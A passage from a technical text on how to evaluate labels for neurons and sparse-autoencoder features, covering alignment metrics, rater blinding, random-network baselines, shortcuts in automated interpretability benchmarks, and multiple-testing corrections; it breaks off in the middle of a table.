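*Catch trials* are items whose correct answer the researcher already knows. Here they can be sets of inputs drawn at random, without regard to any unit. Suppose annotators see 80 real sets of examples and 20 random ones, and they name a pattern in 72 of the real sets and 12 of the random ones. If they always recognise a real pattern, and name patternless sets 60 per cent of the time as they did with the random ones, then the share s of real sets that contain a pattern satisfies

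s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.9,

which gives s = 0.75. Only 60 of the 80 units, not 72, would then have examples with something in common. Even 60 may be too many, because the top examples of a meaningless direction often share a topic, as they did in BERT, and random inputs do not imitate that. The researcher also has to ignore names that are true of the whole dataset. Ten random office emails are all "workplace messages", and an annotator who says so is not imagining anything.

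Different people should name and rate features. Someone who proposed a label has a reason to defend it. Less obviously, she may write "polite messages" while thinking of apologies, and then judge new messages by what she had in mind rather than what she wrote. Her answers will fit the unit well, making the label seem more accurate than it is. In the study by Jin and colleagues, the same annotators wrote the labels and used them to make predictions, so their accuracy partly reflects knowledge that the labels leave out. A second person who had only the words "polite messages" would also mark thank-you notes, and the researcher would learn that the label is too broad.

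## Computing an alignment score

After raters mark which inputs fit a label, a researcher computes a score from their marks. The choice of score matters because several popular ones give the maximum value to labels that are clearly too broad or too narrow. Even a well-chosen score can't correct the raters' mistakes.

### Two lists and four formulas

Oikarinen and colleagues show that almost every published score compares the same two lists: the unit's activation on each input in the probe dataset, and a judgement of whether the concept is present in that input. The judgements can come from raters, an existing dataset or a language model. An entry can stand for a whole text, a word or, in network dissection, a pixel. Oikarinen and colleagues add that nobody should score a label on the inputs that suggested it.

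Many scores first reduce both lists to yes or no. For example, a unit might count as firing when its activation is in the top 5 per cent, and the label might count as fitting when at least half the raters say it does. Every input then belongs to one of four groups, and the letters below stand for the number of inputs in each:

| | Label fits | Label does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | B (both) | U (unit only) |
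| Unit stays silent | L (label only) | N (neither) |

*Recall* is the share of the unit's firings that the label fits:

recall = B / (B + U).

*Precision* is the share of label-fitting inputs on which the unit fires:

precision = B / (B + L).

*Intersection over union* (IoU) is the overlap score of network dissection, counted here in inputs instead of area:

IoU = B / (B + U + L).

*Correlation* needs no cut-off, because it uses the full lists. If aᵢ is the activation on input i, cᵢ is the judgement, m is the number of inputs, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list, then

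r = (1/m) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c).

It is 1 if the two lists rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Papers differ in which quantity they call precision and which they call recall, so readers should check which convention a paper uses. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction and the activations as the truth, so recall is the fraction of firings that the label predicted. Other researchers treat the unit as a detector and the concept as the truth, so their precision and recall are swapped relative to the usage here. IoU and correlation are the same under both conventions.

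Precision measures claim (a), that the unit fires on the inputs its label describes, and recall measures claim (b), that it fires on nothing else.

### The "pets" neuron

The toy neuron that fires on dogs and cats shows how the scores differ. Oikarinen and colleagues give it six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the first three. Four candidate labels then score as follows:

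| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every picture that makes the neuron fire shows an animal, and recall doesn't count the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, on which the neuron stays silent. Precision has the opposite weakness. It is perfect for "dog", and even for "cat", which accounts for only one of the three firings. Unlike recall and precision, IoU puts "pet" alone at the top. Correlation is also a perfect 1 for "pet", with 0.71 for "dog" and 0.45 for "cat", but it is undefined for "animal", because a label that fits all six pictures doesn't vary. A probe dataset therefore needs some inputs that the label does not fit.

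In what may be the most common test, raters see a unit's top-activating examples and say whether the label fits each one. If they approve 18 of 20, the label scores 0.9, which is its recall on the strongest activations. The score doesn't depend on L, the number of inputs that fit the label but don't activate the unit, because raters never see those inputs. A high approval rate therefore doesn't rule out a label that is too broad. For example, "written in English" would get a perfect score for almost any unit in the email model.

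### Two sanity tests for scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this observation into two tests of the scores themselves. Both start with a unit and the list of judgements for its correct label. In the *missing labels test*, the researchers delete a random half of the "yes" judgements, which simulates a label that is too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they add random "yes" judgements until there are about twice as many, which simulates a label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. The researchers counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

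They ran the tests on units from image and language models in eight settings, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if, in every test, it fell for more than 90 per cent of units. Five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, correlation, F1, cosine similarity and AUPRC. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Cosine similarity* resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages first. *AUPRC* combines precision and recall over every possible cut-off for the judgements. The table gives results for real units, including some scores that failed. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the two lists agree. AUC, the score that Delisle and Tan used, is the chance that an input on which the unit fires is rated above one on which it doesn't, with ties counting as half.

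| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

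Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs. A label that fits those ten inputs and ten others is wrong half the time it applies, but it agrees with the unit on 9,990 inputs, so its accuracy is 0.999. Its AUC is even higher, at 0.9995, while its IoU is only 0.5. A perfect label would score 1 on all three. SAE features fire rarely by design, so accuracy and AUC are poor choices for them unless the researcher controls which inputs enter the test, as Delisle and Tan did with their near misses.

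The last row of the table shows that even a good formula can give misleading scores if the inputs are poorly sampled. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used correlation to score machine-written labels for language-model neurons, taking half of their sample from the strongest activations and half at random. Later work on SAE features used the same design. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 per cent and 25 random ones. If the right label covers that 0.2 per cent, a label twice as broad wrongly covers another 0.2 per cent, and 25 random inputs have only about a 5 per cent chance of including any of it. Correlation on such a sample is therefore close to recall. This would explain why Huang and colleagues found rather low F1 scores for labels that had very high correlations in the earlier work.

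Inputs written to fit a label cause the reverse problem. A researcher who asks a language model for ten apologies will count those ten as fitting the label and a batch of ordinary emails as not fitting it. Some of the ordinary emails are apologies too, so she misses some texts that fit. Precision is still usable despite these omissions, but it favours labels that are too narrow. Huang and colleagues therefore measured precision on generated texts and recall on existing ones, and combined the two into an F1 score.

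In a further experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose meaning is known, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how reliably the correct pairs ranked highest, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87, AUPRC with 0.84, and IoU and F1 with 0.81. Recall reached 0.67, and correlation on a top-and-random sample 0.66. Scores that use full activations have an advantage here because any cut-off discards information and no single cut-off suits every unit. However, cosine similarity has the flaw that it changes when the same constant is added to all of a unit's activations. Precision reached 0.80 despite failing a sanity test, so a score that fails such a test may still be good at picking the best of several labels.

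IoU and F1 tie because each can be calculated from the other:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order, but an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67, so a reader comparing scores across papers needs to know which metric each paper used.

Oikarinen and colleagues call their tests necessary but not sufficient, and a required drop of 0.001 is a low bar. The tests also assume that the original judgements are correct. The program adds or removes labels at random, and when the researchers used real broader categories instead, such as "animal" for "dog", the results were nearly the same. Human raters' mistakes can depend on whether the unit fired, and neither version imitates this kind of error.

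### How lenient raters change the score

In an invented example, a unit labeled "apologies" fires on 20 of 1,000 messages. Eight of the 20 are clearly apologies, and the other 12 are ambiguous, like "Unfortunately the room is taken". Of the 980 messages on which the unit doesn't fire, ten are clearly apologies.

Three groups of raters judge all 1,000 messages. Strict raters accept only the clear apologies. Lenient raters who don't know which messages made the unit fire accept nine of the 12 ambiguous messages that did. They are just as lenient with the 980 messages that didn't, and accept 98 of them (the ten clear apologies and 88 doubtful ones). Lenient raters who know which messages made the unit fire are lenient only with those. They accept the same nine ambiguous messages, but only the ten clear apologies among the other 980.

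| Raters | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8/20 = 0.40 | 8/18 = 0.44 | 8/30 = 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Lenient, blinded | 17/20 = 0.85 | 17/115 = 0.15 | 17/118 = 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Lenient, not blinded | 17/20 = 0.85 | 17/27 = 0.63 | 17/30 = 0.57 | 0.73 |

Recall more than doubles when raters are lenient, whether or not they are blinded. A researcher who shows lenient raters only the 20 firings will therefore report 0.85, unable to tell that strict raters would have given 0.40.

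IoU and correlation do better as long as the raters are blinded. Leniency then lowers both scores, as it should, because the raters are in effect using a broader concept, something like "messages that might disappoint somebody", and the unit doesn't fire on most of the messages that fit it. But when the raters know where the unit fired, IoU rises to 0.57 and correlation to 0.73, although the unit and the messages are the same. The raters have copied part of the first list into the second, so the score partly measures how well the first list agrees with itself. No formula that uses only the two lists can detect this, so the raters need to be blinded even when the score is sound.

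The raters who knew may have learned something from seeing the nine ambiguous messages together with the eight clear ones. Perhaps all of them belong to one category that "apologies" describes badly. That would be a good reason to write a new label, which the researcher would then have to test on fresh messages with blinded raters. She can't use the 0.57 as evidence for the new label, since the same raters would have produced a similar number if they had simply decided doubtful cases in the unit's favor.

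### The Concept Alignment Score

Some networks have human concepts built in. A *concept bottleneck model* looks at a photograph of a bird and first predicts a list of concepts that people chose in advance, such as "curved beak". It then predicts the species from those concepts. In the simplest version, each concept gets one number per picture, which the researcher can compare with reference labels in the usual way. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept by a whole list of numbers instead, so that the model can keep more information about the picture. A list has no single activation to compare with a judgement, and they devised the *Concept Alignment Score* to deal with this. It works as follows:

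1. Take one concept and collect the network's representation of it for each of N test inputs.
2. Have a clustering program sort the inputs into ρ groups with similar representations.
3. Check how uniform the reference labels are within the groups.
4. Repeat for every concept and for different values of ρ, from 2 up to N, and average the results.

The measure of uniformity in the third step is

h = 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C),

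where H(C) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an input has the concept, and H(C | Π) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the input's group. Suppose 50 of 100 birds have red wings, so that H(C) is 1 bit. If the program finds two groups of 50, one with 45 red-winged birds and the other with five, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits and h is 0.53. Perfectly sorted groups would give 1, and two groups with 25 red-winged birds each would give 0.

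The average in the last step makes the final score harder to interpret. When ρ equals N, each input is alone in its group, so the group's labels are uniform by default. When ρ is half of N, a typical group has two members, and two random birds have the same label for red wings half the time. By this estimate, a representation unrelated to red wings would still score roughly 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is much weaker evidence of alignment than it looks.

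The score also measures only whether the representation separates inputs with the concept from those without it, not whether the network does so by detecting the concept. If every cardinal in the dataset has red wings and every crow has black ones, a network that groups pictures by species will also group them by wing color, even if it uses no information from the wings.

In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) applied the score to a network that finds its own concepts. They also calculated F1 after pairing concepts with their best match. This tends to inflate F1 for a network with many concepts, because some pairs will match well by luck. Both scores need a dataset in which people have already marked concepts, so the researchers also asked 72 people to choose the image that best represented a concept,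 to find the image that didn't belong among images of one concept, and to name a concept from a set of images.

Alignment scores with similar names can measure different things. In *LogicCBMs* (2025), "concept alignment" means the average similarity between the concept activations of inputs in the same class. On photographs of birds, the paper's new model scores 0.93 and a standard concept bottleneck model scores 0.86. The calculation doesn't use human judgements of the concepts. A network that gave all birds of the same species the same activations would score perfectly, even if it marked every crow as having red wings.

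### Reference labels are judgements too

People also made the labels in existing datasets, so using those labels doesn't avoid the trouble with raters. The standard dataset for concept bottleneck models is CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one online worker marked which of 312 attributes it showed and said how certain the marks were. Koh and colleagues later cut the list to 112 attributes and replaced the marks with a majority vote for each species, so all photographs of a species have the same labels. Most researchers use this version.

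Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the two sets of labels agree on only about 82 per cent of photograph-concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84 per cent for the labels the workers were most certain about, so hesitant guesses are not the main cause of the mismatch. The researchers give three reasons for it. First, a feature typical of the species, such as grey legs, may be hidden in the photograph. Second, the vote removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Third, the workers made mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head was visible.

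Standard concept models match the species-level labels about 95 per cent of the time. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that went by what each photograph shows would agree with those labels on only about 82 per cent of pairs, so the standard models must be recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes. The exact ceiling is uncertain because only one worker labelled each photograph, which leaves the share of disagreement due to worker error unknown. A model that identified attributes more accurately than the workers could exceed 82 per cent without inferring them from the species.

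Their other experiments support this explanation. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the concept's score in a Concept Embedding Model fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. They also trained a network in which each concept score depends on one small patch of the picture. With species-level labels, which reward the network for finding whatever identifies the species, it mostly used the head to detect concepts about the body, wings and tail. With the workers' labels for each photograph, it relied on the head much less.

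Errors in the reference labels can also lower a good unit's score. Suppose a concept is present in 100 of 1,000 photographs and a unit fires on exactly those. If the labels miss 20 of them and wrongly include 20 others, the unit's measured accuracy is 96 per cent, but its IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. To tell whether the unit or the labels are at fault, a researcher has to look at the photographs on which they disagree, and she should do this blind as well.

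*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports a related problem with *probes*, small classifiers that learn to detect a concept from a network's activations. It finds that probes often reach high accuracy by relying heavily on spurious correlations, as a boat detector might rely on water. A probe can therefore be accurate without having found the direction that represents the concept, although researchers often take accuracy as a sign that it has. The paper recommends additional checks, including whether the probe responds to the part of the image that contains the concept and whether its answers stay the same when the image is altered.

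Even accurate annotations cover only what somebody thought to mark. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) found learned concepts that matched nothing in an existing set of annotations. One responded to ships' masts, which nobody had marked, and another to the pale stripe on a dog's face, which differed in size from the marked parts. The researchers propose the C²-score, which uses no human annotations. For every image on which a concept fires, it describes the pixels responsible using the features of another network, DINOv2. It then measures how similar these descriptions are across images and subtracts the similarity that a random concept would produce. The researchers report that the score correlates with how interpretable people find the concepts. But it measures only whether a concept responds to similar things, so one that consistently fires on masts will do well even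 if its label is "sails".

### Checking a score against human perception

Researchers seldom test whether an alignment score agrees with what people see. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested their own score this way in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. The score measures how well one network's SAE features match another's, so it involves no labels, but the experimental design would also work for labels.

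Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives of the researchers, saw the top-activating images for a feature in one image network. Below these were two more sets of images from a second network. One set belonged to the feature that was meant to correspond to the first, and the other to a random feature. The volunteers clicked on the set that looked more similar, and guessing would have been right half the time. Over 2,063 trials, the results were as follows:

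| Features shown | Correct set chosen |
|---|---|
| From SAEs trained without any matching | 51.7% |
| From matched SAEs, low alignment | 58.6% |
| From matched SAEs, high alignment | 66.5% |

The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times higher when alignment was high than when it was low (95 per cent interval 1.24 to 1.81), in a statistical model that allowed for differences between volunteers and between features. The score therefore tracks something people can see. As in word intrusion, the volunteers couldn't have produced this result by judging generously.

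The agreement is modest, though. The researchers chose features from the two ends of the scale. They trained a simple classifier on a few features of one network and applied it to the corresponding features of the other, where its accuracy had to be above 0.9 for "high" alignment and below 0.2 for "low". Even this large difference changed the volunteers' success rate by only eight percentage points, and they still picked the wrong set in a third of the high-alignment trials. Success also varied far more between features than between volunteers, so a high score is weak evidence that people will recognise the match for any particular feature. Dhimoila and colleagues say the experiment doesn't validate every component of their score or prove that each feature they selected has the right meaning.

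## Comparing the score with random baselines

Suppose a label for the email neuron scores 0.85. To judge that score, researchers compare it with a *random baseline*, the score the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. They obtain the baseline by randomizing the network, part of the sparse autoencoder, or the label, and repeating every other step. If the baseline is 0.50, the label has probably captured something, but if it is 0.83, nearly all of the label's score comes from the procedure.

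### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to track the photographs. The analysis tested many places separately but didn't allow for the fact that some would match the photographs by chance.

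*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on an untrained BERT with random weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averages the activations over each sentence. It then tests whether the directions in which these averages vary most correlate with the sentiment of the review. Some correlations are significant at the 5 per cent level, but they are weak and, according to the paper, would probably not remain significant after a correction for the number of tests.

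In a second result from the paper, probes trained to predict sentiment from each layer of the ordinary, trained BERT all did far better than guessing. But none did significantly better than the same probes trained on 100 copies of BERT, each with new random weights, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this problem, because probes on a random network can predict sentiment. Even a random network gives each word its own fixed list of numbers, so reviews that contain "wonderful" and reviews that contain "dreadful" have different averages, and a probe can learn the difference.

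The comparison with random copies gives a simple significance test. If B is the number of copies, and k of them score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 is just enough for a test at the 5 per cent level.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

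The same paper separates four failures that researchers often group together. *Estimation error* means that the result would change with another sample, random seed or setting, or that chance findings were accepted because nobody corrected for the number of tests. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation allowed fits badly, as when a researcher insists on one short label for a neuron that fires on both apologies and train times. *Non-identifiability* means that incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. A *mismatch between measure and claim* means that the researcher measured one thing and reported another, as when she shows that a probe can read sentiment from a layer but reports that the network computes the sentiment.

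The paper illustrates non-identifiability with a tiny network. Units A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. With either unit switched off, the output still equals the input, so the other unit alone seems to explain the behaviour. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between these two explanations. But setting either unit to 1 while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both units matter.

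The untrained BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. Correcting for the number of tests reduces estimation error, and comparing with a random network exposes many mismatches. Neither removes non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems. Even if a trained network scores higher than every random copy, two incompatible explanations may still fit it.

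### Randomising the network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this baseline to SAE features. They took the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they stood before training |
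| Re-randomised | All weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomised, word vectors kept | All weights except the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input and output |
| Control | The input vectors, with a new one each time a word occurs |

They trained SAEs on several layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature. In a test called *fuzzing*, the same model then received passages with some words marked and used the label to judge whether the feature fires on those words. The score is AUC, and guessing gives 0.5.

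In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlap, and only the control is near chance. Heap and colleagues show this mostly as curves but also give scores for some individual features. Sixteen features from the trained network score between 0.63 and 0.99, and two from the first layer of the control score 0.50 each. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise reports that SAE features of a randomly initialised GPT-2 can get high automated scores.

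Some features show how this is possible, because they respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. One feature in an untrained Pythia network fires on the word "trainers". Its top examples are about trainers at a tennis club, simulators for practising tasks, and running shoes. Someone who saw only the tennis club example might have concluded that the network had learned the concept of a coach. Another feature, in a re-randomised network, fires on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company, and in Tony Stark.

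A little algebra suggests why an SAE can find them. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list, mostly zeros, that records which words are present, and D holds a vector for each word. A layer that multiplies its input by random weights R produces

Rx = (RD)z.

The vectors have changed, but the sparse list z is the same, and an SAE may be able to recover it. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with such steps may preserve the sparse structure or even add to it, but they did not establish which effect matters more in language models. The control scores badly because no word has a consistent vector, so no feature can specialise in a particular word.

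The trained and random networks have similar average scores, but their features differ. In the trained network, features in later layers tend to fire on a wider range of words, and some of them still have accurate labels. In the random versions, most features fire on only one word or a few, and those that fire on more tend to have worse labels. Single-word features are easy to label, which raises the random versions' average. Among the sixteen trained features, the four from the two earliest layers shown average 0.94 and the four from the two latest average 0.71. The sample is small, but it suggests that a trained network could fail to outscore a random one partly because it has learned things that are harder to put into words.

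The result also has exceptions. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had found that automated scores did distinguish trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Other measures can distinguish trained from random networks when the score does not. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, SAE features of the random GPT-2 do not reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start.

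### What an untrained network already carries

A label with a high score can still be true in light of these experiments. The label "the word 'trainers'" would describe the feature's firings in the untrained network very well. Claims (a) and (b), that the unit fires on inputs of this kind and on nothing else, can both be true of a network that has learned nothing. The random network shows that a high score is not enough to infer that training produced the feature, or that the model uses it, which is claim (c). The comparison has no bearing on claim (d), whether a reader of the label understands the model.

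A layer can contain information about a concept even if it scores no better than a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from BERT's activations. Only the middle layers of the trained model did significantly better than random copies of the model. The other layers still contain much of the information, because a word's input vector already contains a good deal of it and random layers don't destroy it. Comparing against the random copies therefore measures only what the trained layers add.

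The comparison isolates the contribution of whichever weights the researcher randomises. Another experiment in the paper used Pythia's activations on place names to predict the places' latitude and longitude. The input vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. After a pass through random layers the figure was about 38 per cent, and the trained layers did somewhat better, by a clearly significant margin at the end of the network. But the random version kept the trained input vectors, which got their geographical information from training. The test therefore shows whether the later layers improved on the input vectors. Testing whether the model as a whole had learned any geography would require randomising the input vectors too.

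### Randomising part of the sparse autoencoder

An SAE may divide a network's activations in the wrong places even if the network has learned a great deal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial data with known features. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and generated each activation by adding about 20 of them together. Some features appeared in about one sample in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000, to imitate the uneven frequencies in real models. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

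All four SAE designs reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. TopK, which keeps exactly the k strongest features for every input, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, but doing this well doesn't guarantee that they have found the right features.

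Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. An SAE has an encoder, whose weights determine when each feature fires, and a decoder, whose weights set the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. The Frozen Encoder baseline keeps the encoder's directions at their random starting values, and the Frozen Decoder baseline does the same for the decoder's. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder baseline, training can change the decoder's random starting directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

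They ran all of these on Gemma-2-2B, a trained language model. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features and then use the labels to decide which of 100 passages made each feature fire. Half of the passages did. The ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and its Soft-Frozen version 0.88, although the paper's summary gives 0.87 for the baselines. The table shows the other measures. Concept probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts something like the sentiment of a review, where chance is 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

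| BatchTopK SAE | Variance explained | Concept probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match ordinary SAEs. The scores in their summary, 0.69 for concept probing and 0.73 for editing, come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the ordinary SAE on every measure. Across two language models and two SAE designs, the ordinary SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept probing and in 20 of 30 on editing.

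The Soft-Frozen score of 0.88 needs the most care because that SAE is only partly random. Its encoder trains freely, and the encoder determines when a feature fires, which is what the label describes. The decoder can also learn, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting point. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a target unrelated to the start, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

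The Frozen Encoder is a fairer test of labels, since random weights largely determine when each of its features fires. About 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7, which is worryingly high for random directions but still far below the share for fully trained SAEs. The test used randomly chosen passages as its non-firing examples. These are easy to tell from passages where the feature fires, so the test may have made all the SAEs look more alike than they are.

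Frozen versions of TopK also came close to the ordinary TopK SAE on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK succeeded on artificial data because the set-up was simplified. It could equally mean that the measures used on Gemma are too crude to detect a real advantage.

Gemma itself is fully trained in all these comparisons, so the baselines test the effect of training the SAE and provide little evidence about what Gemma learned. Claims (a) and (b) may still be true of a frozen feature. The editing results are relevant to claim (c). If changing features with random directions can alter a model's answers, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model uses the features the SAE found.

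### Withholding or shuffling the label

Both baselines rest on the assumption that the score depends on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that the right answers in several public test sets can be guessed without the label. The main example comes from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their labels and scores. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 and 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, in which a language model had judged whether marked words fit a label.

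Neuronpedia's software had cut each firing passage to 17 tokens (words or parts of words) around the token where the feature fired most strongly. That token was therefore the ninth in 91 per cent of these passages, and the software marked it. In passages where the feature didn't fire, the software placed the marks by a procedure that almost never chose the ninth token. Someone who answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked will nearly always be right, regardless of the label. Non-firing passages also had more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in firing passages, so counting the marks also helps someone answer without using the label.

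Chen measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of firing passages that get a "yes" and the share of non-firing passages that get a "no":

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models that read the label | 0.838 |
| "Yes" if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 |
| The same rule, if the marks in non-firing passages are placed at random | 0.880 |
| Counting the marks | 0.969 |

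The figure of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia stored the passages and the language models' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring software's code and had to infer which version had run. If that inference is wrong, the marks in non-firing passages would have been in other places. When those marks are placed at random, the ninth-token rule's score falls to 0.880, and its lead over the language models is no longer significant. The counting result doesn't depend on where the marks were, so it still supports the main conclusion that a score of 0.838 on these items is not, by itself, evidence that a label is right.

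That doesn't mean the language models used the shortcut. Each had only 16 items on which the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and they rarely followed the rule on those. For example, they accepted nine or ten of the 11 firing passages in which the ninth token had no mark. However, their accuracy was somewhat higher for features on which counting worked well, and Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks.

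The shortcut also may not change which labels look best. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to predict the activations of 49 features from their labels. The average correlation with the real activations was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on new passages cut at random points, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the new ones. But the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, and a test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the shortcut had reordered the features. With one scorer and 49 features, the test could have missed a modest reordering. On this evidence, comparing features within one test set is safer than relying on a score's size or comparing scores from different test sets.

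*Shuffling* gives each feature a label that belongs to another feature. On the new passages, shuffling the labels lowered Jev's correlation from 0.331 to 0.013 and lowered the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, from 0.194 to 0.019, so both models had clearly used the labels.

Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if it beats every rule that ignores the label, and if shuffling the labels brings it down to the level of those rules or below. The requirement to beat every rule seems too strict. In a set of neurons that OpenAI released in 2023, the five passages with the strongest firings come first for each neuron. A rule that ignores the label and predicts activity on those five gets a correlation of 0.227, more than Jev's 0.197 or the 0.160 of OpenAI's GPT-4 predictions. Yet Jev's score fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the labels, so the labels must have contributed most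 of it. The drop after shuffling therefore shows what the label adds even when a shortcut makes the size of the score hard to interpret.

However, shuffling is an easy test to pass, because a random feature's label will usually be about something quite different. For a unit that fires only on apologies, the label "polite messages" would easily beat a random one, even though it is too broad. Swapping labels between features that fire on similar texts would be a harder test. A score that stays high after shuffling supports neither claim (a) nor claim (b). The comparison doesn't show whether a feature came from training. The "trainers" feature of the untrained network would pass, because its score would drop if its label were replaced with another feature's.

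Test sets can avoid the shortcuts. Cutting passages at random points, as Chen did, removes the clue in the ninth token. Copying the pattern of marks from firing passages to non-firing ones should remove the remaining clues in fuzzing, though Chen only derived this mathematically. Partial repairs can create new clues. The current version of EleutherAI's scoring software no longer centres passages by default, but it marks the same position in every non-firing passage, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978.

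### Testing many features at once

The problem in the salmon study also arises whenever a researcher searches a whole SAE for features related to a topic. Suppose she tests 32,000 features for a link with sentiment at the 5 per cent level, and 200 of them really have one. Even if she finds all 200, about 5 per cent of the other 31,800 will also pass by chance. That adds 1,590 false positives, so only about 11 per cent of the features she finds are really linked to sentiment.

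The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. She would accept a feature only if its p-value were below 0.05/32,000, or about 0.0000016. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5 per cent, but it misses many real links. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the *false discovery rate*, the share of discoveries that are false on average. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with i × q/m, where m is the number of tests and q the rate she will tolerate. She accepts every feature up to the last one that falls within its limit. With ten features and q = 0.05, the five smallest p-values might be:

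| Rank | p-value | Limit | Uncorrected | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
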